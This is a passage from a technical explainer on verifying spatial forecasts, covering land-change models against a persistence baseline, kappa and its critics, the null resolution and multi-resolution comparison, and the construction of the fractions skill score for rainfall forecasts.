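Some of the models also used information that a real forecaster would not have. In seven applications (not necessarily the seven winners), the modellers took the total amount of each category from the later map, so the test measured only how well the model located the change. Others used maps of protected areas or similar data from after the forecast's start. For Worcester, Massachusetts, the modellers avoided this by leaving out roads and protected areas and using only slope and surface geology.

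Pontius and colleagues looked at many factors that might explain why some applications did better, and the amount of observed change had the strongest relationship with the figure of merit. Every application with a figure of merit below 15% came from a landscape where less than 10% of the area changed. They point out that rare events are hard to predict, and that a model may have very few examples to learn from. One of the two Dutch applications had 15 land categories, with seven years of data for calibration and four for validation. Each transition from one category to another covered less than 1% of the country.

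Part of the relationship is arithmetic, though. If a share $p$ of a map changes, placing that much change at random gives a figure of merit of roughly $p/(2-p)$, which is 2.6% when 5% of the map changes and 25% when 40% does. A figure of merit of 25% would be impressive in the first landscape but no better than chance in the second.

Some of the apparent change between two maps may be classification error, because map producers are often satisfied with 85% accuracy and many data sets show less than 15% change. Participants suspected this in three of the applications. Random errors would mostly add misses, which lower the figure of merit. But they would lower the accuracy of the model and of persistence by the same amount, so they would rarely change which is more accurate.

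Audiences who saw the results usually asked which model was best. Pontius and colleagues refuse to say, with good reason. The models worked on different landscapes, with different cell sizes and numbers of categories, and some were given the correct totals while others had to predict them. A single model can also produce very different maps depending on its settings, which the exercise did not vary. The modellers also had different aims. The agent-based model in Cho Don, Vietnam, was built to explore scenarios with local people, not to predict exact locations.

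A ranking by percentage correct would also have favoured models that predict too little change. The Santa Barbara model's error stayed close to that of persistence because the model underpredicted change. Some participants said they had felt pressure to claim good performance to get papers published, and a ranking would presumably have increased that pressure.

### The advantage of caution

The effect of predicting little change is easier to see when several models are compared on the same landscape. Paegelow, Camacho Olmedo and colleagues (2014) tested three common software tools on one square kilometre of pasture and returning woodland in the French Pyrenees in *Benchmarking of LUCC modelling tools by various validation techniques and error analysis*. They calibrated the tools on maps from 1989 and 2000 and predicted land cover in 2009. Land cover changed on 17.34% of the area between 2000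 and 2009, so persistence was 82.66% correct. All three tools scored lower, with CA_Markov at 80.9%, Land Change Modeler at about 76% and Dinamica EGO at 71.75%.

CA_Markov came closest to persistence because its predictions were the most cautious, with about a third as many false alarms as misses. Yet Land Change Modeler had the highest figure of merit. Change was hard to place because most of it was exchange, in which a category gains area in one spot and loses about as much in another. Paegelow and colleagues also combined the tools by copying the changes that Land Change Modeler had predicted correctly into the CA_Markov map. This roughly doubled the figure of merit and raised accuracy to 82.68%, level with persistence. A forecaster could not do this in advance, because identifying the correct changes requires the 2009 map.

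The same trade-off appears in machine-learned models. In Lucknow, Phapale and Sharma trained each of their neural networks with and without extra weight on the rarer land categories. Without it, the networks came within about 0.2 percentage points of persistence. With it, they fell about 2 points behind, but the figure of merit rose from 20.8% to 22.0% for the plain network and from 19.3% to 21.0% for the one with an attention mechanism, which learns which parts of the input to emphasise. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

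The random forest's figure of merit was 20.3%, in the middle of the networks' range, although it was much less accurate than any of them. The figure of merit alone doesn't show how many more false alarms the forest produced. About 26% of the changes it predicted were correct, compared with 36% for the weighted attention network. Both are short of the half needed to beat persistence, even though 89% of the city's new built-up cells lay within 200 m of land that was already built up.

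In *TerraNostra-Bench*, Mozaffari, Castaño and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off adjustable. Their models reconstruct yearly global land use on a 1-km grid from coarser data, and some also receive their own map of the previous year. A threshold controls how much a model relies on that earlier map. Adjusting it recovered up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the models still detected more change than persistence, which detects none. The coarse data already describe how land use develops, so this is not a pure forecast. The reference maps are also the output of a model.

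At least one recent model reportedly beats a no-change map. *Geospatial Diffusion for Land Cover Imperviousness Change Forecasting* (2025) describes a diffusion model, a neural network that generates maps by gradually removing noise, for predicting paved and built surfaces across the contiguous United States a decade ahead. The paper reports that the model does better than the no-change map at scales below a kilometre in a varied set of test regions.

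One possible reason is that imperviousness is a percentage, so a forecast can be partly right. Suppose a bare cell has a 20% chance of being completely paved. A yes/no map should leave it bare, because it will probably not change. But a forecast of 20% paving beats persistence, with an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 (counting full paving as 1) compared with 0.20.

For graded quantities, the predicted change can also be scored by itself. *Desertification Forecasting in Semi-Arid Regions* (2026) subtracts the latest map from both the forecast and the outcome and correlates the two differences. It also multiplies the predicted change by a factor between 0 and 1 and looks for the factor that gives the smallest error on the training data. A best factor of 0 would mean that the predicted changes only make the latest map worse. The paper also tests persistence alongside three simple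 extrapolations, including a linear trend for each cell.

### The dispute over kappa

Many land-change studies report neither persistence nor the figure of merit and rely on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cells on which the forecast and the later map agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if the cells of each map were shuffled at random. Kappa is therefore a skill score whose null model is a random map with the same number of cells in each category as the forecast.

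A shuffled map is a very weak baseline for a model that starts from last decade's map. In the example of 1,000 cells, the forecast and the later map each have 350 city cells and 650 farmland cells, so $p_e$ is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. The model's kappa is (0.94 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545) = 0.87, which looks excellent but is lower than the 0.89 for persistence. Even a model that adds 50 new city cells at random gets about 0.80, because nearly all of the old map is still correct.

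Pontius (2000) argued that the standard version of kappa is usually inappropriate for comparing maps and proposed separate versions for location and quantity. In 2011, he and Marco Millones rejected these versions too and called on the profession to abandon kappa. They objected mainly to randomness as a baseline, because knowing that a map is better than a shuffled one rarely helps anyone decide what to do with it. Foody agrees in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* that chance agreement is irrelevant to a map's accuracy, and adds that kappa models it badly.

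Other researchers kept the formula and replaced the random map. Van Vliet, Hagen-Zanker and colleagues (2013) explain in *A fuzzy set approach to assess the predictive accuracy* that standard kappa assumes random allocation given only the size of each category. Kappa Simulation, a version introduced in 2011, starts from the first map and randomises only the transitions. In the example, the 300 city cells stay city on both maps, so they always agree. Each farmland cell has a 1 in 14 chance of changing on each map, so the two maps agree on it by chance with probability (1/14)² + (13/14)² = 0.867. Over the whole map, $p_e$ becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.867 = 0.907.

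| Forecast | Correct | Figure of merit | Kappa | Kappa Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 20 hits | 94.0% | 25% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Persistence | 95.0% | 0% | 0.89 | 0 |
| 50 random farmland cells | 90.7% | 4% | 0.80 | 0 |

Kappa Simulation is a clear improvement because copying the old map no longer earns credit. But the model scores 0.35 even though it is less accurate than persistence. A positive value shows that a model places transitions better than chance, which is much easier than beating persistence when change is rare. The objection that nobody expects land to change at random also applies to Kappa Simulation.

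Standard kappa remains common. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, examined 200 articles that cite the 2011 call to abandon it. Only a quarter avoided kappa and reported the suggested replacement, while another quarter used kappa and did not report the replacement. *Predicting Future Built-Up Land Cover from a Yearly Time Series* (2025) compares six methods for predicting built-up land at nine sites in the United States. The best method, a small neural network, has an average kappa of 0.73. The study warns that labelling a whole scene "not built-up" could be 95% accurate, but it does not include persistence among the six methods. Last year's map would be a much stronger baseline than a map with no built-up land. A kappa of 0.73 for the whole map therefore can't show how well the network predicts new building.

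The suggested replacement is to split the errors into quantity error and allocation error. For predicted change, Varga and colleagues calculate them as

$$\text{quantity error} = |F - M| \qquad \text{allocation error} = 2 \times \min(F, M)$$

and add any wrong hits to get the total. In the Hungarian simulation, quantity error covers 0.41% of the area and allocation error 2.12%, so most of the error came from putting change in the wrong places. In the example of 1,000 cells, the model has 30 misses and 30 false alarms, which makes all 60 of its errors allocation error. Persistence has 50 misses and no false alarms, so all 50 of its errors are quantity error. Merging cells into larger blocks can reduce allocation error but leaves quantity error as it is, which gives the model a chance to overtake persistence on a coarser map.

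## At what resolution does a land-change model overtake persistence?

A model that puts a new housing estate one cell too far east makes two errors at grid scale, which is the double penalty. On a coarser map, both errors can fall inside the same cell and cancel out. Researchers can therefore coarsen the forecast and the observed map together in steps to find the cell size at which the model does as well as persistence.

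### Merging cells into blocks

To compare two maps at coarser resolutions, an analyst follows these steps:

1. Divide both maps into square blocks, such as 2 × 2 cells.
2. Record what share of each block belongs to each category.
3. In each block, take the smaller of the forecast and observed shares for every category and add them up. The sum is the agreement, and the rest of the block is error.
4. Average the error over all blocks.
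5. Repeat with larger blocks until a single block covers the whole map.

The analyst then does the same for persistence, with the latest map in place of the forecast. If $f_j$ and $o_j$ are the forecast and observed shares of category $j$, the error in a block is

$$1 - \sum_j \min(f_j, o_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |f_j - o_j|$$

Suppose a forecast block is 75% farmland and 25% city, while the observed block is 50% farmland and 50% city. The overlap is 50% farmland plus 25% city, so the error is the remaining 25%. When each block is a single cell, the formula gives the ordinary percentage of wrong cells.

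A simpler method gives each block the category that covers most of it. This tends to eliminate rare categories quickly (Costanza 1989, *Model goodness of fit*). New housing seldom fills most of a large block, so the method could delete much of the change being forecast.

Here is a 4 × 4 grid of farmland on which two cells become city (N). The lines mark the 2 × 2 blocks.

```
Observed        Predicted
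. . | . .       N . | . N
. N | . .       . . | . .
----+----       ----+----
. . | . .       . . | . .
. . | . N       . . | . .
```

The model predicts two new city cells, both in the wrong place. Its 2 misses and 2 false alarms give an error of 4/16. Persistence has only the 2 misses, so its error is 2/16. In 2 × 2 blocks, the top left block is one quarter city on both maps, so the model makes no error there. It still has one city cell too many in the top right and one too few in the bottom right. When the whole grid is one block, both maps have two city cells, so the model has no error.

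| Block size | Model's error | Persistence's error | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 4/16 | 2/16 | −1 |
| 2 × 2 cells | 2/16 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 cells | 0 | 2/16 | 1 |

A model's null resolution is the cell size at which it is exactly as accurate as persistence. Here it is twice the original cell width, which would be 60 m for 30 m cells.

At grid scale, a model beats persistence when it has more hits than false alarms. With one-way change, the same rule applies to blocks. Harati and colleagues explain that a miss and a false alarm in the same block become a hit and a correct rejection. In the earlier 1,000-cell example, the model had 20 hits, 30 misses and 30 false alarms. If five pairs change in this way, the model has 25 hits and 25 false alarms and ties with persistence. So if a model predicts the right amount of one-way change, its null resolution is the block size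 at which half of its predicted changes match a real change in the same block.

### The error that merging cannot remove

Larger blocks can remove allocation error, because a change in the wrong cell may still be in the right block, but they cannot remove quantity error. If a forecast has 100 city cells too many, the surplus remains however the analyst draws the blocks. When one block covers the whole map, position no longer matters, so only quantity error remains.

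The split between quantity and allocation error therefore depends on the area used to calculate it. *A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets* (2026) calculates it for maps of built-up land within 1-km tiles. If one tile has ten built-up cells too many and the next has ten too few, each tile has only quantity error, but when the two tiles are combined, the same 20 errors are all allocation error.

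Quantity error also determines whether a null resolution exists. Suppose farmland becomes city and never the reverse. If $C$ cells change, persistence has $C$ errors at every block size, since nothing can cancel them. A model that predicts $P$ changes has at least $|P - C|$ errors, and it beats persistence over the whole map if $0 < P < 2C$. A model that predicts more than twice the real amount of change loses to persistence at every block size, even if it finds every cell that changed.

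A random forest that Phapale and Sharma tested in Lucknow also has no null resolution, although land there changed in several directions. Its quantity error is 10.1% of the area at every resolution. Persistence has a total error of 8.1% at grid scale, and merging cells cannot increase it, so the random forest always does worse.

The four neural networks are also less accurate than persistence at grid scale, but they predict the amount of change better, with quantity errors of 0.7% to 3.9% compared with 4.5% for persistence. All four would therefore beat persistence if one block covered the study area.

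### The Ipswich watershed

Pontius, Huffaker and Denman introduced the null resolution in 2004, in *Useful techniques of validation for spatially explicit land-change models*. They tested the Geomod model in the 22 towns of the Ipswich River watershed in northeastern Massachusetts. Geomod divides land into developed and undeveloped and predicts only new development. They compared it with persistence and with random placement, which they represented by spreading the predicted change evenly across the landscape.

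Geomod's null resolution was about 1 km. At finer resolutions, persistence was the most accurate, followed by Geomod and then random placement. At coarser resolutions, Geomod and random placement both beat persistence but were nearly indistinguishable from each other.

At fine resolutions, Geomod placed development better than chance but did worse than persistence. Beyond 1 km, it beat persistence but was hardly better than random placement, so it did not clearly beat both at any resolution. Its advantage over persistence beyond 1 km came almost entirely from predicting roughly how much land would change, and is therefore not evidence that Geomod can predict the location of development to within about a kilometre.

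### Why random placement wins on coarse maps

We can divide the earlier map of 1,000 cells, on which 50 farmland cells become city, into ten blocks of 100 cells. Suppose the new city cells appear in five of the blocks, ten in each. A forecast that spreads the change evenly puts five new city cells in every block, so it is wrong by five cells in all ten blocks and makes 50 errors. Persistence predicts no new city cells, so it is wrong by ten cells in five blocks and also makes 50 errors.

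If the same growth is spread equally over six blocks, the even forecast makes 40 errors and beats persistence. When all the blocks with change have the same amount, an even forecast of the right total beats persistence if more than half of the blocks contain change. The even forecast's null resolution depends only on how widely the real change is scattered. Any model with the right total could therefore do well on fairly coarse maps where building occurs nearly everywhere.

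The null resolution has a serious weakness as a measure of skill. If there is any net change, a model given the correct total must beat persistence at some coarse resolution, however badly it places the change. The measure is more informative when compared with the null resolution of random placement. If a model tied with persistence at 500 m and random placement did so only at 5 km, the model would have placed change well. In Ipswich, the model and random placement both overtook persistence at about 1 km.

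### Results from the 13 applications

Pontius and colleagues used the null resolution and the figure of merit as the two summary statistics in their 2008 comparison of 13 applications. Seven applications beat persistence on the original cells, without any coarsening. The Worcester application, another use of Geomod, beat persistence at a resolution of a few kilometres.

In seven applications (not necessarily the same seven), most errors came from placing change a fairly short distance from where it occurred. Pontius and colleagues report that errors shrank when they merged cells into blocks 64 cells wide, or about 2 km for the Worcester data. In their view, large errors at grid scale may only mean that the data are more detailed than necessary. *Resolution and predictability* (Costanza and Maxwell, 1994) describes the same trade-off, in which finer resolution provides more information about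 a pattern but makes the pattern harder to model accurately.

That is a reasonable argument when nobody needs the detail, as in Worcester. But a block 64 cells wide contains 4,096 cells, and many misses and false alarms could cancel out within it by chance. The seven applications that used the correct totals had no quantity error, so any with net change were certain to beat persistence once a block covered the whole area.

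Data preparation had the opposite effect in an application to the Netherlands. The Land Use Scanner model worked with 36 categories and allowed several to share a cell. For the comparison, the modellers used eight categories and gave each cell the one that covered most of it. This inflated the categories that often dominate a cell and shrank those that usually cover a small part. As a result, the forecast appeared to have a larger quantity error than persistence, and it would lose to persistence even if the whole country were treated as one cell. Pontius and colleagues attribute this to the conversion, which altered the maps more than the model's predicted changes did.

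### Null resolutions for twelve American areas

*Geospatial Diffusion for Land Cover Imperviousness Change Forecasting* gives the most detailed recent set of null resolutions. Its diffusion model forecast imperviousness in 2021 from maps up to 2011. The researchers averaged forecast and outcome over blocks from 120 m to 3,840 m wide, calculated the mean absolute error at each size, and interpolated to find the block width at which the model's error equalled that of persistence. This width was about 0.7 km for all twelve areas together, but it differs by a factor of more than ten between individual areas. The table gives growth as the average increase in impervious surface, in percentage points.

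| Area | Growth 2001–2011 | Growth 2011–2021 | Null resolution (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Williston | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Miami | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Wilmington | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Dallas | 1.72 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| Sacramento | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Denver | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Chattanooga | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Spokane | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Beaumont | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
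| New York | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.66 |
| Chicago | 0.76 | 0.30 | 2.16 |

The researchers expected finer null resolutions where more had changed, and the table broadly supports this. Chicago is the clearest exception. It grew more than Las Vegas in the second decade, but its null resolution is eleven times as coarse. The researchers point out that Chicago's growth had fallen by more than 60%, while the model had been trained on the earlier, faster growth. A forecast that repeated the earlier growth would have predicted about 2.5 times the real amount. Impervious surface never decreases in these data, so that forecast would have been less accurate than persistence at every block size.

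Predicting far too little change seems to do less harm than predicting far too much. In Williston, North Dakota, growth was more than five times as fast as in the previous decade, yet the null resolution is 0.37 km. If the model assumed the earlier pace there too, it predicted too little change. It would then have missed much of the growth, but persistence misses that growth too, and the model would have produced few false alarms.

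These figures may be better than a real forecast could achieve. The researchers held back only the 2021 map and trained the model to reproduce maps from 2016 and 2019, which a forecaster in 2011 would not have had. They also tried a separate model for each of four patterns of growth, assumed persistence for a fifth group of land with almost no growth, and reported an overall null resolution below 0.1 km. But they had sorted the land into these groups by its growth from 2001 to 2019, which includes eight years of the period that the models were supposed to predict.

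### What the curve shows about errors

A graph of error against block size also shows roughly how far misses are from false alarms. If the error falls steeply when the blocks grow from 1 km to 2 km, many misses and false alarms that were in separate 1 km blocks must share a 2 km block.

In *Comparison of Three Maps at Multiple Resolutions*, Castella, Pontius and Peethambaram (2011) used the agent-based model SAMBA to simulate Cho Don, Vietnam, from 1990 to 2001 on 32-m cells. They divided the disagreement into quantity error, allocation error within larger squares and allocation error between those squares.

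Half of the disagreement was allocation error inside squares 506 m wide, about the size of an average village. Someone who wants to know how much forest each village will have could ignore that half. Much of the rest arose because the model put forest and shrub in the wrong part of the district, north instead of south or the reverse. Merging cells into village-sized squares does not fix this error. The researchers traced it to differences between the simulated and real transitions from crops and shrub, so the modellers have something specific to correct.

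In the mountain pine beetle study, the distances are much larger. The error curve falls most steeply between blocks of 128 and 256 cells (about 51 to 102 km) for the logistic regression, and between 256 and 512 cells (about 102 to 205 km) for the random forest. Harati and colleagues conclude that logistic regression has the better allocation, because its false alarms are closer to the outbreaks it missed. Both simulations predict the observed amount of infestation, so both must beat persistence once the blocks are large enough. Beating persistence at 100 km would still be of little use to a forester choosing which stands to inspect.

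These distances are approximate because block edges are arbitrary. On the 4 × 4 grid, suppose the model's predicted cell moves from the top left corner to the cell just right of the real change in the second row. The prediction is now closer but falls across a block edge, so in 2 × 2 blocks the model's error rises from 2/16 to 4/16, and the model no longer ties with persistence. An analyst can check for this by shifting the blocks and repeating the calculation.

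### Gains and losses that cancel

So far persistence has had the same error at every block size, because all change went in one direction. When categories both gain and lose land, merging cells also reduces the error of persistence. Suppose one forest cell in a 2 × 2 block becomes farmland and one farmland cell becomes forest. Persistence is wrong in half of the cells, but the block's shares of forest and farmland stay the same, so persistence has zero error over the block. A model that correctly predicted both changes would beat persistence at grid scale but only tie with it in 2 × 2 blocks, so coarsening can hide skill as well as create it.

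In the Costa Rican application, Pontius and colleagues found about ten times as much change that cancels out across the country as net change. If the whole country were treated as one block, the error of persistence would fall to about 9% of its value at grid scale. The cancelled changes do not matter to someone who only wants to know the total area of forest. But an ecologist would count cutting old forest in one place and planting trees in another as change, even if the total area stayed the same.

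Some of the change that cancels out when cells are merged is classification error. In Lucknow, 3.6% of the cells that were built-up in 2010 appear as farmland in 2020, which Phapale and Sharma consider more likely to be misclassification than demolition. If the maps also contain opposite errors nearby, merging the cells cancels them out. Coarser comparisons may therefore be more trustworthy when most of the two-way change is error, but less informative when it is real.

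### Costanza's single number

The idea of comparing maps at several resolutions is older than the null resolution. Hargrove et al. (2006) list Costanza's 1989 procedure among the early methods that plot agreement against window size. It uses the same overlap of shares as the block method, but in a moving window. Costanza then averages the fit over all window sizes:

$$F_t = \frac{\sum_{w=1}^{n} F_w\, e^{-k(w-1)}}{\sum_{w=1}^{n} e^{-k(w-1)}}$$

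Here $F_w$ is the average fit in windows $w$ cells wide, $n$ is the width of the largest window, and $k$ sets how quickly the weights decline. All window sizes count equally when $k$ is 0, and only the smallest few matter when $k$ is 1. Costanza found a $k$ of 0.1 adequate for land use. With that value and a large map, windows up to ten cells wide supply about 63% of the total weight.

He applied the procedure to 2,479 square kilometres of the Louisiana coast with six habitats, such as salt marsh and swamp forest. The CELSS simulation model started from the 1956 map and predicted the 1978 habitats. He compared its predictions with those of persistence and a Markov model, which changed the habitats at the rates observed between 1956 and 1978 but placed the changes at random.

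| Forecast | Fit at one cell | Weighted fit ($k$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| CELSS | 85% | 88.2% |
| Persistence | 81% | 81.6% |
| Markov model | 69% | 76.1% |

CELSS already beat persistence at the scale of single cells, with a skill score of 0.21 relative to persistence. The score rises to 0.36 for the weighted fit, which includes larger windows. Costanza interprets the faster rise in the model's fit with window size as a sign that it matched the general pattern of habitats. He also wanted a measure that could help tune the model's parameters, so 1978 may not have been an entirely independent test.

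The Markov model did worse than persistence on single cells and on the weighted fit, but better in the largest windows. It had no skill in placing change. It did better in those windows because its totals were closer to those of 1978, since Costanza had taken its rates from the same period. Geomod and random placement produced the same result in Ipswich fifteen years later.

Turner, Costanza and Sklar (1989), in *Methods to evaluate the performance of spatial simulation models*, point out that two maps with the same proportions fit perfectly when the window covers the whole area. One of their test maps is another flipped upside down, and the two fit perfectly at that window size despite their very different patterns.

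A single weighted fit is convenient for ranking many runs of a model or tuning its parameters automatically. It also gives some credit for near misses without letting the largest windows decide the result. But it does not show the Louisiana Markov model overtaking persistence, and the choice of $k$ affects how far behind the model appears. A smaller $k$ would narrow the gap by giving more weight to the large windows.

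The null resolution avoids the choice of weights, but it doesn't show how much the model and persistence differ on either side of the crossing. A model could be much less accurate than persistence below 1 km and barely more accurate above it. *Components of information for multiple resolution comparison between maps* argues that how measurements change with resolution can be more important than the result at any one resolution. That is a good reason to publish the full curves for the model, persistence and random placement. Doing so takes little extra work, since Costanza's average and the null resolution both already require the fit at a range of sizes.

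## How is the fractions skill score built?

The fractions skill score (FSS) avoids the arbitrary edges of blocks by placing a window around every cell. In *Scale-selective verification of rainfall accumulations from high-resolution forecasts of convective events*, Roberts and Lean (2008) used it to test whether finer weather models forecast rain better, and at what scales. Researchers have since applied it to volcanic ash, oil spills and floods.

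### From two maps to two sets of fractions

The calculation has six steps:

1. Put the forecast and the observations on a common grid.
2. Choose a threshold that defines an event, such as more than 1 mm of rain in an hour.
3. Turn both maps into yes/no maps, with 1 in every cell that exceeds the threshold and 0 in the rest.
4. Centre a square window on each cell and work out what fraction of the cells inside it have the event, once for the forecast and once for the observations.
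5. Square the difference between the two fractions at each cell and average the squares over the map.
6. Divide this average by the largest value it could take with those fractions, and subtract the result from 1.

The analyst then repeats the last three steps with wider windows to see how the score changes with scale.

The standard way to get a common grid is to interpolate the forecast to the observation grid, as Mittermaier notes in her study of interpolation. Roberts (2008), in *Assessing the spatial and temporal variation in the skill of precipitation forecasts*, instead moved the radar data to the model's 12-km grid. This smooths the observed rain before the comparison, because a short, heavy downpour rarely fills a cell 12 km wide.

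Roberts explains the fractions with an example on a grid of 5 × 5 cells. Maps with the same counts could look like this, where R marks a cell above the threshold:

```
Forecast        Observed
. . . . .       . . . R .
. R R . .       . . . R .
. R . R .       . . R R .
. . . . R       . . . . R
. . . R .       . . . . R
```

The central cell has rain in the observations but not in the forecast. Wider windows around it give these fractions:

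| Window around the central cell | Forecast fraction | Observed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 cells | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 5 × 5 cells | 6/25 | 6/25 |

The forecast is completely wrong for the cell itself, nearly right for the 3 × 3 window and exactly right for the 5 × 5 window.

### The formula

Let $f_j$ be the forecast fraction in the window around cell $j$, $o_j$ the observed fraction, and $N$ the number of cells. The average squared difference, or fractions Brier score (FBS), is

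$$\text{FBS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(f_j - o_j)^2$$

This is the mean squared error with fractions in place of amounts of rain. Multiplying out the square gives $f_j^2 + o_j^2 - 2f_jo_j$. The product $f_jo_j$ is positive only if the window contains both forecast and observed events, and it makes the error smaller. If no window contained both, all the products would be zero and the error would be as large as those fractions allow:

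$$\text{FBS}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_j f_j^2 + \sum_j o_j^2\right)$$

The fractions skill score is then

$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{FBS}}{\text{FBS}_{\text{worst}}} = \frac{2\sum_j f_jo_j}{\sum_j f_j^2 + \sum_j o_j^2}$$

It is 1 when the fractions match in every window, and 0 when no window contains events from both maps.

In the example, 2 cells have rain on both maps, 4 only in the forecast and 4 only in the observations. With single cells as windows, the squared differences add up to 8 and the worst possible total is 6 + 6 = 12, so the FSS is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. If cells outside the map count as dry, the FSS rises to 0.84 with 3 × 3 windows and 0.96 with 5 × 5 windows. It stays below 1 with 5 × 5 windows because only the central cell's window covers the whole map. The other windows cover parts of it, and some of those parts have more rainy cells on one map than on the other.

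At grid scale, the formula reduces to the familiar counts of hits ($H$), misses ($M$) and false alarms ($F$):

$$\text{FSS} = \frac{2H}{2H + M + F}$$

Like the figure of merit, the score leaves out correct rejections. With only one kind of event, the two measures always rank forecasts in the same order at this scale. In the example, the figure of merit is 2/10, or 20%.

The formula ignores correct rejections, so the score depends on which side of the threshold counts as the event. Lledó, Haiden and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF* that counting the cells below the threshold gives a different result. Each map in the example has 19 dry cells, and 15 cells are dry on both. If "dry" is the event, the same forecast has a grid-scale score of 30/38 = 0.79 instead of 0.33.

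**The FSS divides the forecast's error by a value calculated from the forecast's own fractions and the observed ones.** An ordinary skill score divides it by the error of a null model, such as persistence. An FSS of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the forecast closes 80% of the gap between a null model and a perfect forecast, and persistence might score 0.9 on the same day. To find out whether a forecast beats persistence, a researcher has to score the latest observed map in the same way and compare the two results.

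Antonio and Aitchison (2023) point out in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* that the worst value is often one no forecast could have. When the windows are so wide that nearly all of them contain some observed rain, a forecast with any rain must have rain in some of the same windows.

The unusual denominator does have the advantage that forecasters gain less by smoothing their forecasts. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (Antonio, 2026) compares the FSS with a recent score that uses the same fractions but divides by the error of an outside reference, such as climatology. Forecasters can raise both scores by making the forecast fractions smoother than the observed ones. When the two sets of fractions have a correlation of 0.5, smoothing can add about 0.1 to the newer score but only about 0.01 to the FSS. Smoothing lowers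 the squared error, but it also lowers the worst possible error, which the FSS divides by, so much of the gain cancels out.

### A rain band in the wrong place

A simple case shows how the score responds to displacement. Suppose a band of rain one cell wide runs from the top of a large map to the bottom. The forecast places an identical band $d$ cells too far east. The windows are $w$ cells wide, and both bands are far from the east and west edges.

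A window that contains the observed band has rain in one of its $w$ columns, so its observed fraction is $1/w$. In each row of the map, $w$ windows contain the observed band, so the squared observed fractions add up to $w \times 1/w^2 = 1/w$. The squared forecast fractions have the same sum.

A window can contain both bands only if it is wider than $d$. In that case $w - d$ windows in each row contain both, and in each of them the product of the fractions is $1/w^2$. The score is therefore

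$$\text{FSS} = \frac{2(w-d)/w^2}{1/w + 1/w} = 1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

For windows no wider than $d$, the products are all zero and so is the score. At $w = 2d$ the score is exactly one half. A band 4 cells out of place has these scores:

| Window width (cells) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSS | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

At grid scale, a band 40 cells out of place would also score zero, but with wider windows the band closer to its observed position scores higher. The score approaches 1 slowly as the window widens, reaching 0.9 when the window is ten times as wide as the displacement.

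Researchers also use the result in reverse, to estimate how far out of place a forecast's rain typically is. If the score reaches one half in windows 80 km wide, the estimate is about 40 km. Antonio and Aitchison cite a 2018 study by Gregor Skok and Nigel Roberts in which such estimates correlated well with the displacements in real forecasts.

The estimate is reliable only when the rain areas are narrow compared with the displacement. A band 10 cells wide that is displaced by 4 cells still overlaps the observed band in 6 of its 10 columns. It therefore already scores 0.6 at grid scale, and no window gives a score of one half.

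The score also depends on the direction of the error, because the windows are square. For a single rainy cell displaced by $a$ columns and $b$ rows, the same reasoning gives a score of $(1 - a/w)(1 - b/w)$ when $w$ exceeds both $a$ and $b$. With a window twice as wide as the displacement, the score is 0.50 if the cell has moved along a row and 0.42 if it has moved the same distance diagonally. Skok, in *Analysis of Fraction Skill Score properties for a displaced rainy grid point*, found that direction can change the score by up to about 0.1. A difference of a few hundredths between two forecasts' scores might therefore come from the direction of their errors.

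### Absolute and percentile thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed amount, such as 1 mm in an hour. If the model produces too much rain everywhere, more forecast cells than observed cells exceed it, and no window is wide enough to remove the difference. In very wide windows, every forecast fraction approaches the share of the whole map where the event was forecast, and every observed fraction approaches the base rate. If the forecast has $B$ times as many events as the observations, the score approaches

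$$\frac{2B}{1+B^2}$$

| Events in the forecast compared with the observations | FSS in very wide windows |
|---|---|
| The same number | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times as many, or two thirds | 0.92 |
| Twice as many, or half | 0.80 |
| 3 times as many, or a third | 0.60 |
| 5 times as many, or a fifth | 0.38 |

The penalty for moderate errors is mild. A forecast with rain over twice the right area can still score 0.8, which someone might easily mistake for the score of a good forecast.

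A percentile threshold removes this limit. With the 95th percentile, the analyst calculates a separate cut-off for each map so that the wettest 5% of cells count as events. Both maps then have the same number of events, and the score approaches 1 as the window approaches the size of the map. The score now measures only how well the forecast places its heaviest rain.

Another reason to use percentiles is that, with an absolute threshold, forecasting too many events can raise the score. If the forecast rain band that is 4 cells out of place is widened to 9 cells with the same centre, it just covers the observed band, and each row has 1 hit and 8 false alarms. The grid-scale score rises from 0 to 2/10 = 0.2, although the forecast has rain in nine times as many cells as observed.

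Antonio shows that this is a general weakness. If two forecasts differ only in how often they predict the event, the one that predicts it too often can have the higher FSS, unless its fractions match the observed pattern very closely or the windows are very large. By his formula, if forecast and observed fractions are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation equal to the observed mean, a forecast with the right number of events scores 0.50, while one with 73% too many scores 0.58. Antonio concludes that researchers should use the FSS only after removing the bias, for example with percentile thresholds.

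Percentile thresholds are sound for comparing positions, but they hide errors in rainfall amount, which may matter more to the user. A forecast of 5 mm where 50 mm fell can get a perfect score if its wettest cells are the right ones. A flood forecaster would also need the score for an absolute threshold, or at least the ratio of forecast to observed events. Roberts checked this ratio before relying on percentiles. Forecast and observed events were within a factor of two of each other except for hourly amounts above 1 mm, and he considered the difference small enough for a study of position to be worthwhile.

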